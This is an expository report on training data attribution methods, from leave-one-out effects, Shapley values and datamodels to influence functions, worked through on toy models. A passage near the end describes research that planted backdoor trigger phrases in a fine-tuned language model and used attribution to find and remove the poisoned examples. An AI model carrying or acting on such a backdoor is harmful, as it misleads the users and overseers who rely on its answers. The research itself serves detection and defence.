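# Selecting Training Examples That Explain a Model's Individual Prediction

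## Explaining a prediction by the examples a model learned from

An example-based explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model by showing a few items from the model's training data. For example, in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave a picture of three grizzly bears to a neural network that labels animal photographs with better than 90 percent accuracy on photographs outside its training set. Their method returned three similar training photographs labelled as grizzlies. These are *supporting examples*, which push the model towards the prediction. It also returned three *opposing examples*, which looked like the picture but were labelled as some other animal, and so push the model away from the prediction.

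Lists like these can reveal mistakes in the data. The same network mislabelled 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the strongest opposing examples included the same four training photographs, each of which showed an antelope but had a label such as "zebra" or "elephant". Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope shares the frame with something bigger, and they suggested removing such photographs.

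This explanation is persuasive, but it is a claim about causes, which nobody can check just by looking at the four photographs. Yeh and colleagues also ran a rival method on the same network for a photograph of a rhinoceros, and it selected different training photographs, which they judged useless. Either one of the methods was wrong about the rhinoceros or the two measure different things.

### The task

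Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, write the task as a function $\psi(f, D, x_t)$ that returns $k$ training examples. Its inputs are a trained model $f$, the training set $D$ and a *test point* $x_t$, the input whose prediction needs explaining. Most methods first score all the training examples. In the formulation of *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), an attribution method gives each of the $n$ training examples an *attribution value*, a number for its contribution to the prediction. The $k$ examples with the highest values form the explanation.

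Unlike a training example, a test point usually has no label, and the definition leaves open which one to use. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, use the label that the model predicted. The explanation then concerns why the model predicted "deer", whether or not the animal was one. The definition also leaves open the choice of *behaviour*, the quantity that the values divide among the training examples, such as the loss at the test point or the raw output for one class. Finally, an example's value is specific to one training run. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed can change it considerably.

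### The working parts, on a model with one parameter

Suppose a model estimates the weight of a fish from a photograph. It extracts the fish's length $x$ and multiplies it by one learned number $\theta$. The training set has five photographs, of fish with lengths 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 in arbitrary units, and every fish weighs twice its length. The longest fish weighs 14, but its label is 4 because whoever typed it dropped a digit.

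*Parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. This model has one parameter, $\theta$, while ResNet-18, the image network Sarvmaili and colleagues used in their experiments, has about 11 million. The *loss* measures the error on one example. Here it is $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$, where $y$ is the label. The *training loss* is the average loss over the training set. The *gradient* is the slope of a loss with respect to each parameter, which for one fish is $(\theta x - y)x$.

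The training loss is lowest at $\theta = 1.3$, well below the true 2. At that point the four correctly labelled photographs have gradients of −0.7, −6.3, −11.2 and −17.5, which sum to −35.7, and the mislabelled one has a gradient of +35.7. Training has stopped where the gradients cancel out, so if one example is removed, $\theta$ has to move to a value where the remaining gradients sum to zero.

How far $\theta$ moves depends on the curvature of the training loss. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to the parameters. With one parameter it is a single number, here the average of $x^2$, which is 20. Shifting $\theta$ by 0.1 from its best value therefore adds $\tfrac12 \cdot 20 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.1$ to the training loss. When the Hessian is large in some direction, even a small shift in that direction raises the loss over the whole training set sharply.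 For ResNet-18 the matrix would have about 121 trillion entries, so many methods in this area are designed to avoid forming it in full.

Real networks are trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly draws an example or a small batch at random, computes its gradient, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.01, drawing the fish of length 4 gives a gradient of −32 and moves $\theta$ to 0.32. The examples behind every step can be identified, and some methods use this by adding up the steps.

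The last piece is the *kernel*, a function $k(a,b)$ that measures the similarity of two data points and equals an inner product $\langle \phi(a), \phi(b) \rangle$ once some map $\phi$ has turned each point into a list of features. (An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results.) For plain numbers, $k(a,b) = (1+ab)^2$ is a kernel whose features are $1$, $\sqrt2\,a$ and $a^2$. With $a=1$ and $b=2$ the formula gives 9, and so does the sum over features, $1+4+4$. The *radial basis function* or RBF kernel is

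$$k(a,b) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert a-b \rVert^2).$$

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, faster when $\gamma$ is larger. With $\gamma = 0.5$, two points at distance 1 have similarity 0.61, and two points at distance 3 have similarity 0.01. Its feature list is infinitely long, but the formula gives the inner product without requiring the list.

### Three things an explaining example can be

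The fish model predicts a weight of 1.95 for a new photograph of a fish with length 1.5, but the correct weight is 3. Which training photograph explains the prediction of 1.95?

| Training photograph | Prediction if trained without it | RBF similarity to the test point | Average RBF similarity to the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| length 1, label 2 | 1.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| length 3, label 6 | 1.85 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
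| length 4, label 8 | 1.75 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| length 5, label 10 | 1.60 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| length 7, label 4 | 3.00 | below 0.001 | 0.23 |

If an explanation has to name a *cause* of the prediction, the answer is the mislabelled fish of length 7. Without that photograph, the model would have predicted 3.00, and removing any other single photograph shifts the prediction by at most 0.35. If the explanation should show what the model *treats as similar*, the answer is the fish of length 1, since length is the only feature the model extracts. Leaving that photograph out would have changed the prediction by about 0.01. If the explanation should show a *typical member* of the data, the answer is the fish of length 4, which has the highest average similarity to the whole set. This answer would be the same for any other test point and any other model trained on these photographs, because the calculation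 uses neither the test point nor the model.

So each of the three lists has a different photograph at the top. Which examples count as similar also depends on the kernel. A plain product of lengths would have ranked the fish of length 7 as the most similar to the test point, because it is the longest.

In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) make much the same distinctions among influential instances, similar examples and prototypes (the usual name for typical members). The choice of method also matters in practice. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour and Wallace (2021) found that, on language tasks, simply retrieving similar training texts selects different examples than gradient-based estimates of influence do.

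*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows that the training examples that most affect a prediction are not always the ones most similar to the test input. The paper compares two models trained to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training photographs of each, on a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. The first was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, whose prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values between the test photograph and training examples. For this model, a training photograph's effect depended largely on its similarity to the test photograph. Fish that were close to it, pixel by pixel, mostly helped the prediction, dogs close to it mostly hurt, and distant photographs had almost no effect. The second model was Inception v3, a deep network, with only its top layer trained on the task. The training photographs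 that most helped it recognise the fish included some dogs, even though the model's internal representations of those dogs were very different from its representation of the fish.

Kernel machines are attractive for explaining predictions because the similar training examples appear in the formula for the prediction, so showing them comes close to showing the reasons for it. A deep network's output has no obvious formula of this kind, so anyone who offers similar examples as reasons for it also has to show how those examples contributed to the prediction.

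### Tasks that look alike

Feature attribution explains a prediction by parts of the input, for instance by highlighting the pixels that raised the output for "bear". According to *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a page in the documentation of the software library quanda, feature attribution got most of the early attention, critics found it unreliable and hard to understand, and work on training data is one of several responses. Koh and Liang note that feature attribution takes the model as fixed and explains the prediction in terms of it, which leaves open where the model came from. The two approaches can be combined. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) studies which regions of which training images mattered. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built the language model Steerling-8B to be interpretable from the start (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*,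 2026). It traces its outputs to input tokens, human-readable concepts and training data, though for training data its users retrieve *similar* text.

Nearest-neighbour search on raw inputs is an older and simpler method that finds the training images whose pixels are closest to the test image's. It doesn't use the model at all. Hanawa and colleagues propose a test that ranks the training examples twice, once for a well-trained network and once for a network with random parameters. A ranking by pixels is identical both times, so it cannot explain how the trained network works. Pixel similarity can also get the direction of a training example's effect wrong. When Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to separate handwritten ones from sevens, they found many training sevens that made it worse at recognising a particular test seven.

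One method for language models is to search the training data for text that matches the response. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about four and a half seconds to find the long, unusual stretches of a response that occur there word for word. This is useful for checking where a phrase might have come from, but the search doesn't use the model's parameters, and Liu and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the retrieved documents as having caused the output. Renaming variables in program code can also hide the source from this kind of search, because each new name breaks a verbatim match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports an experiment in which, after renaming, the true source no longer ranked first for passages longer than 15 tokens.

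### Where the methods come from

The question of how one data point affects a fitted model comes from statistics. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed deleting each observation in turn and measuring how far the estimated coefficients move. Simple algebra gives this change from the original fit, without rerunning the regression. In a well-known set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962, Cook found that deleting 1951 moved the estimate most. The regression fitted 1956 worst, but deleting that year had little effect by comparison, so an odd example isn't necessarily influential. Cook also gave a version that measures the change in the *predicted value* at a chosen point, which is this report's question applied to linear models.

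*Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) sets out how a model's parameters respond when the weight of one training example changes slightly, a result on which Koh and Liang later built. This response is called the influence function, which *Concept Influence* (2026) traces to work by Hampel in 1974. Early applications were small, and Koh and Liang mention one with 24 data points and 10 parameters. In 2017 they made the calculation feasible for neural networks by using gradients and Hessian-vector products, which avoids computing the full Hessian matrix. By 2023 Grosse and colleagues had scaled the approach up to large language models.

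Kernel-based methods developed alongside this work, largely for other purposes. In 2016 Kim, Khanna and Koyejo published MMD-critic, which uses a kernel-based distance between distributions to pick prototypes from a dataset, along with examples that the prototypes represent badly. In the same year two groups developed the kernelized Stein discrepancy to test whether a sample fits a given distribution. Neither tool was designed to explain a single prediction. Yeh and colleagues came closer in 2018 by writing a network's output as a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples. Sarvmaili and colleagues then turned the Stein discrepancy into a method for explaining predictions. They objected that influence-based methods all work through the model's parameters, and that isolating one example's contribution to the parameters requires either rough approximations or access to the training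 run.

Researchers have since used attribution for other purposes, such as choosing training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the field should judge attribution by its value for pretraining decisions, but still names explanation as its distinctive use. The paper notes that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the ones to train it on next.

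## What it means for a training example to be responsible

The mislabelled fish counted as the cause of the prediction of 1.95 because a model trained without that photograph would have predicted something else. To make this a definition, write $f(x_t; S)$ for the behaviour at the test point $x_t$ when the model learns from the set of examples $S$. The *leave-one-out effect* of a training example $z_i$ is

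$$f(x_t; D) - f(x_t; D \setminus z_i),$$

where $D \setminus z_i$ is the training set with $z_i$ taken out. With the predicted weight as the behaviour, the photographs of lengths 1, 3, 4 and 5 have effects of 0.01, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, and the mislabelled one has an effect of −1.05. A positive number means that the example pushed the prediction up. Many papers use the loss as the behaviour, or subtract in the opposite order, so the sign of an attribution value means little until one has checked the convention.

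The definition considers one deletion at a time, from an otherwise complete training set. Most of the trouble with it comes from that.

### Groups, averages and datamodels

The effect of removing a group $R$ is likewise $f(x_t; D) - f(x_t; D \setminus R)$, and in general it differs from the sum of its members' separate effects. Removing the fish of lengths 4 and 5 together would lower the prediction by 0.73, to 1.22, although their separate effects add up to only 0.55. When only one is removed, the other still offsets part of the mislabelled photograph's influence on the prediction. Most practical methods ignore this difference. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source library of attribution methods, states the working assumption that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects.

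Group removal can also show how many training examples a prediction depends on. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues took 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 for training. For each test image, they looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify it on average. They estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would be enough for about half of the test images, and fewer than 40 for a fifth. Retraining confirmed the misclassification in over 90 percent of cases. By this measure, five training images will rarely include everything that a prediction depends on.

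*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied them to training data. Imagine putting the $n$ training examples in a random order and adding them one at a time, with a new model trained after each addition. Each example gets credit for the change in the behaviour when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

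$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus z_i} \frac{f(x_t; S \cup z_i) - f(x_t; S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

Ghorbani and Zou argue for this average, the Shapley value, from three conditions. An example that never changes anything gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and the values for two test points add up to the value for both together. Leave-one-out effects also satisfy all three conditions, although Ghorbani and Zou say they don't. Only the Shapley value also meets a further requirement in Shapley's original theorem, that the values add up to the difference between training on everything and training on nothing.

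The practical case for Shapley values is stronger. Ghorbani and Zou checked training examples from lowest value to highest and found the mislabelled ones early in all three of their datasets. Checking by leave-one-out effect worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but for the other two models it was about as good as checking at random. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the examples, which means more than a billion models for 30 examples. Ghorbani and Zou therefore added examples in randomly sampled orders and stopped each run when further additions hardly changed the result.

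A *datamodel* replaces the averaging with a regression. Ilyas and colleagues drew random subsets of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction of it, and trained a network on each. For every test image they recorded the margin, which is the raw output for the correct class minus the highest raw output for any other class. Then they fitted a linear function that predicts the margin from nothing except which examples were in the subset:

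$$g(S) = w_0 + \sum_{z_i \in S} w_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution value of $z_i$. The fit includes a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on only some of the training examples. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the data, and the same networks were used for all the test images.

A linear function predicted the results of neural network training surprisingly well. Its predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with real margins averaged over 100 networks per subset. The datamodels also predicted the effects of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, a task they weren't fitted for. Ilyas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the predicted and actual effects.

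Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, derived the weights for the case where each training example is included independently with probability $p$. Without the penalty, $w_i$ is the average of $f(x_t; S \cup z_i) - f(x_t; S)$ over random choices of the other examples. Shapley values average the same differences but give equal weight to every subset size, from empty to nearly complete. The leave-one-out effect is the single difference when all the other examples are present.

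Saunshi and colleagues also explain when the linear fit should be good. If overlapping training sets produce similar behaviour, interactions between examples can have little effect, and they use this stability to prove a bound on the fit's error. On 1,000 test images, they found that stability was low near the decision boundary and that the linear fit was better where the network was confidently right or confidently wrong. This limits the fit's use for explanation, since people often ask about borderline predictions.

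### Two identical copies

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a test point the label of the closest training example. Suppose the closest example is a photograph labelled "deer" that appears twice in the training set, and every other photograph is labelled "antelope". Deleting one copy doesn't change the prediction, because the other copy is just as close, but deleting both changes it to "antelope".

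The behaviour is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$, where each variable is 1 if its copy is present and 0 if it is absent. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression for redundant training data in general, and contrasts it with complementary data, where a model can answer a question only if it has learned two facts from two different sources. The behaviour is then $z_1 z_2$.

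| Definition | Two copies, either one is enough | Two sources, both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Datamodel weight of each, $p = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Datamodel weight of each, $p = 0.9$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The leave-one-out effect of zero correctly answers the narrow question of what removing one copy would change, since the classifier would still have predicted "deer". But it's useless as an explanation, because a list ranked by leave-one-out effects would give the two photographs that determined the prediction the same value as every irrelevant antelope photograph. In the complementary case, the effects are too large, adding up to 2 although the total at stake is 1.

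Shapley values divide the credit sensibly in both columns, but they are identical, so they don't show whether deleting one example would change the answer. Datamodel weights depend on the fraction of the data in each subset. Small subsets often contain only one copy, so the weights reflect its contribution, while large subsets usually contain both. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar effect on real data, where the fraction used to fit a datamodel affected which kinds of removal it predicted well.

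The problem gets worse with more copies. With ten copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, but its datamodel weight at $p = 0.5$ is about 0.002, because a random half of the data almost never lacks the other nine. The ten weights sum to 0.02, although removing all ten copies has an effect of 1, and the penalty would probably have set the weights to zero. Saunshi and colleagues note that in simple settings like this, adding up individual effects can misestimate a group's effect by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

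One remedy is to fit a richer function. Heidari and colleagues write the behaviour as a sum of a few products, each with one factor per group of training data. The duplicates need only two products, because $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2 = 1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)$. They also tried a variant that links the factors in a chain. On an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups, built to contain both redundant and complementary data, the chain variant cut the prediction error by 89 percent relative to a linear datamodel. The sum of products brought a smaller gain when they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, raising the share of variance explained from 0.579 to 0.668. The linear form therefore often captures much of the behaviour, but it may not do so for a particular prediction. The most direct way to check an explanation is to remove the selected examples together as well as one by one.

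### The linear datamodeling score

Estimates of these quantities need some reference to compare with, and the usual one is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. It tests whether attribution values predict what happens when a model trains on different subsets of the data. The procedure for one test point is:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training set, each with the same fraction of the examples.
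2. Train a model on each subset and record the behaviour at the test point.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution values of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded behaviours, which compares only their rank order.

The LDS for a test set is the average over its test points. For the fish model, we use four subsets of three photographs each, named by the lengths of the fish. One method uses the leave-one-out effects as attribution values, and the other uses the RBF similarities to the test point.

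| Subset | Actual prediction | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 1.83 | −0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 1.41 | −0.84 | 0.93 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 1.22 | −0.94 | 1.21 |

The leave-one-out effects rank the four subsets correctly, so their LDS is 1. The similarities have an LDS of −0.8, which is expected because they ignore the labels. The LDS depends only on the order, so it can be 1 even when a sum is −0.94 and the corresponding prediction is 1.22.

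*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) calls the LDS one of the most widely used measures in recent work, but finds that it takes too much computation to use for tuning a method in practice. According to Park and colleagues, it requires training 100 to 500 models. Nobody retrains a large language model that many times, so *DATE-LM* (2025) instead provides a benchmark of practical tasks, such as selecting training data and filtering out toxic examples.

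Choosing a test also means adopting a view of what responsibility is. Adding up values in the third step assumes that effects are additive, which is false for duplicates. The subsets leave out a large part of the data at random, which is very different from deleting one photograph. Datamodels fit their weights to the quantity that the LDS measures, which is why Park and colleagues describe them as a kind of oracle for the task. A high LDS is good evidence that a method tracks the effects of training data in general, but weaker evidence that the top five examples on one list are the right five.

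### When two runs disagree

So far $f(x_t; S)$ has been a single number, as it is for the fish model. A neural network starts from random parameters and is trained on examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can give different predictions for the same test point. The leave-one-out effect is then the difference between two random quantities, so it also has a distribution.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much of a training example's estimated effect is noise. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training example, from ten random starting points, and used five late checkpoints from each run. For each pair of a training example and a test point, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. The mean p-value was 0.331 with 150 handwritten digits as training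 data and 0.692 with 500 CIFAR-10 images. A value below 0.05 would normally count as a detectable effect. When they fixed the starting point and varied only the order of the data, the means fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so most of the noise on the digits came from the starting point. Larger models were noisier, with a vision transformer averaging 0.786 on the digits under the same conditions that gave 0.025 for the small network.

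These p-values are rough. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 even if no example had any effect, so the average of 0.692 suggests that the test overstates the noise. This is likely because the variance calculation mixes runs from different starting points, although each run with an example is matched to a run without it. The datasets are also tiny. Still, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test examples with a stable effect in most of their experiments, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

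*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of the behaviour over training runs with the example and the distribution without it. The difference can be in the mean, the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, these measures gave different answers. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions of separate runs spread out sharply. A ranking by the mean would not show that the second point had been keeping the runs in agreement. The paper points out that the LDS checks only the mean.

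Mlodozeniec and colleagues also dispute the common view among critics that attribution methods are at fault when they don't match leave-one-out retraining. They call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy", and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose removing an example changes the margin by 0.01 on average, while the margin varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the effect takes 800 independent runs with the example and 800 without it. With only one run of each, the difference would mostly reflect random variation between runs.

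Someone who asks why a network called an antelope a deer usually means the particular network that made the mistake. But averages over training runs describe what the training procedure tends to produce from the data, and Ilyas and colleagues state explicitly that datamodels study a class of models rather than a specific one. If nine runs out of ten get the antelope right, the data alone can't explain why the tenth got it wrong. Fixing the random seed makes the question definite again, but the answer then includes accidents of that seed, such as which examples shared a batch.

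### Three choices behind every attribution value

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, gather these ambiguities into one framework. A claim about influence is definite only once somebody has fixed a behaviour $B$, an intervention $\mathcal{P}$ on the training example, and a counterfactual training process $\mathcal{T}$ that turns the intervention into a changed model. The influence of example $k$ on the test point $x_t$ is then

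$$I(x_t, k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(x_t; \theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(x_t; \theta_D)\big],$$

where $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters of the actual model and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ for those of the changed one. The average is over whatever randomness remains. Common methods make these choices differently, often without announcing them:

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
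| Leave-one-out | any | remove the example | train again |
| Influence functions | usually the loss | give the example slightly more weight | move to the new optimum nearby |
| Gradient similarity | usually the loss | give the example more weight | take one more training step |
| Feature similarity | output of a linear layer | add an artificial loss that ignores the label | take one more training step |

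Li and colleagues call a difference between two methods in any of these columns a *specification mismatch*. *Approximation error* occurs when a method fixes all three choices but miscalculates the result.

To separate the two, they needed a model whose various influences they could compute almost exactly. They used a regularised logistic regression on 20,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST. Its training loss has a single lowest point, so the result of retraining doesn't depend on chance. They changed one choice at a time, ranked 1,000 training examples for each of 1,000 test images, and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. They repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

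| Comparison | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft margin against loss | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hard margin against loss | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Raw output (logit) against loss | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Extra weight of 0.1 against removal | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Five training steps against one | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Inverse-Hessian response against one step | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The perfect agreement in the top row has a short proof. The soft margin compares the correct class with all the others together, and it always rises when the loss falls. Any two behaviours with such a fixed relation give the same ranking of examples, apart from the sign. This holds for a single deterministic outcome, but averaging over random runs can make the rankings differ, because the average of a transformed quantity need not equal the transform of its average.

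The other behaviours measure different things, so they can rank training examples differently without any of the rankings being wrong. Suppose a network's raw outputs for a photograph are 2 for "deer", 1 for "antelope" and 0 for "horse". A training example that raises all three by 1 has a large effect on the "deer" output but none on the loss or either margin. An example that lowers only "horse" improves the loss and the soft margin, but not the hard margin, which compares "deer" only with the highest of the other outputs.

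The most striking result is the near-zero agreement between influence functions and gradient similarity in the last row, since the two methods can look like versions of one idea. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of a single extra training step on an example, which moves the parameters straight along that example's gradient. Influence functions multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, so the parameters move much further in directions where the training loss is almost flat. In the fish model, this would divide every attribution value by 20 and leave the ranking unchanged. With thousands of parameters, each direction has its own divisor, and the ranking can change completely. Both rankings are legitimate, but gradient similarity measures what another step on the example would do now, while influence functions measure where training would settle if the example had counted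 for more.

On FashionMNIST, the effects of removing an example and giving it extra weight agreed almost perfectly when the extra weight was tiny (tau of 0.980), but agreed less as the weight grew. On CIFAR-10, the effects were unrelated even at an extra weight of 0.001. The difference between what the two methods measure is unlikely to fully explain this, because slightly changing an example's weight and removing it should have closely related effects. Numerical noise in the retraining may have contributed.

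When Li and colleagues held all three choices fixed, they found approximation error. Rankings from a linear approximation matched the exact rankings for small changes but diverged from them as the step or the extra weight grew. When the behaviour was the raw output, the approximation stayed accurate at every step size because that output is linear in this model's parameters.

### Which behaviour to attribute

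Nobody can compute the exact influence outside such controlled settings, so Li and colleagues used tasks with deliberately planted harmful examples. They gave a fifth of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, trained a deep network, and ranked the images by their estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 images with verified labels. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0.2 here for guessing. TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities over the course of training, scored 0.349 with the loss as the behaviour and 0.602 with the raw output for the correct class. An influence-function method did better with the loss (0.535) than with the raw output (0.421), and best with the hard margin (0.587). Removing the tenth of the data that TracIn ranked as most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage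 points when the behaviour was the raw output and by 1.1 points when it was the loss.

With language models, the choice of behaviour to explain determined which kind of fault a method could find. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with written explanations. In 500 of them the final answer was wrong, and in another 500 the explanation belonged to a different question. When the behaviour was the model's output for the answer, attribution methods detected wrong answers with areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.94. When it was the loss on the explanation, the areas were 0.11 to 0.13, about the level of guessing. The explanation loss worked better for detecting mismatched explanations, with gradient similarity scoring 0.596, compared with 0.242 using the answer margin.

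A second experiment planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that made the model answer wrongly in certain contexts. TracIn detected the poisoned examples with an area under the curve of 0.872 when it ranked examples by their estimated effect on the output for the wrong answer, and 0.481 when it used the loss on the whole response. Removing the top tenth of the first ranking cut the attack's success rate from 81 to about 5 percent, as low as removing all the poisoned examples did. This is better evidence of causation than the detection figures because it shows how the selected examples affected the model as a group. However, 500 examples taught this fault together, and an ordinary prediction may not come from such a small set of examples.

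*Concept Influence* replaces the loss on a test response with the strength of a direction in the model's internal activations, such as one that researchers associate with "evil" replies. The Hessian calculation stays the same, but the method identifies training examples that strengthen that trait rather than those that made a particular string of words more likely. The paper tested this on four fine-tuning datasets, each half benign and half made up of material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining Qwen2.5-7B reduced its "evil" rating more than the same procedure with ordinary influence functions. This approach is probably better for investigating why a model has become malicious, but it addresses a broader question than why the model gave one specific answer.

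### When two methods disagree

For example, two methods selected different training images for the photograph of a rhinoceros. Yeh and colleagues' method splits the network's output for one class into weighted similarities, and its definition involves no retraining. Influence functions estimate how the loss would respond to a small change in a training example's weight. The methods differ in both the behaviour they explain and the counterfactual, so both lists could be correct, and the disagreement alone is not evidence against either method.

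It also doesn't show that influence functions are accurate, since they might have estimated their own target badly, as they can on deep networks. Checking this requires a reference with the same behaviour, intervention and training process, and enough runs to average out the noise. When two methods share all three choices and still disagree, at least one is wrong, though Li and colleagues caution that the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because two estimates can share the same faulty approximation.

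## Influence functions

Leave-one-out retraining requires training a new model for every example tested. An influence function uses the existing model to estimate the same effect, by calculating how its parameters would change if one example's weight in training changed slightly. The estimate is exact only for a vanishingly small change in weight. Most of the dispute about the method concerns how well it predicts the effect of removing a whole example from a real network's training data.

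### Deriving the formula

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on an example $z$, and let $R(\theta)$ be the training loss, the average of $L$ over all $n$ training examples. Training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ at which $R$ is lowest. The standard derivation, which Koh and Liang give in an appendix, goes as follows:

1. Give one training example $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters are now $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, which minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. Every example already has weight $1/n$ in $R$, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ altogether.
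2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
3. This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon = 0$ that gives $H \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$.
4. Solving for the change in the parameters gives $\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
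5. By the chain rule, the loss at the test point $z_t$ changes at the rate $-\nabla L(z_t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.

Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the predicted change in the test loss when $z$ is gone:

$$\frac{1}{n} \nabla L(z_t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

With this expression as the attribution value, a positive number marks a supporting example, because removing that example would raise the test loss. This assumes the test loss uses the label the model predicted. If it uses the true label, a positive number marks an example that pushed the model toward the correct answer, which differs from supporting its prediction when the model is wrong. Koh and Liang use "influence" for the rate in step 5, which is negative for supporting examples. Work on language models often attributes the log probability of a response instead of the loss, so supporting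 examples are positive again.

The training gradient on the right of the formula is zero for an example that the model fits perfectly and large for one that it fits badly, so outliers tend to rank high for many test points at once. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples, which is weakest where the training loss is almost flat. In their experiment with handwritten ones and sevens, leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training seven look helpful to a test seven, even though some were harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either.

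### The formula on four numbers

Suppose the training set is 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every example, so $H = 1$. The gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$.

By step 4, extra weight on 10 moves the fit up at a rate of 6. Removing it means $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the formula predicts that the fit shifts by −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 actually gives 2. At the test point 2, retraining lowers the loss from $\tfrac12(4-2)^2 = 2$ to 0. The test gradient is $4 - 2 = 2$, so the formula predicts a loss change of $\tfrac14 \cdot 2 \cdot (-6) = -3$, compared with the actual change of −2.

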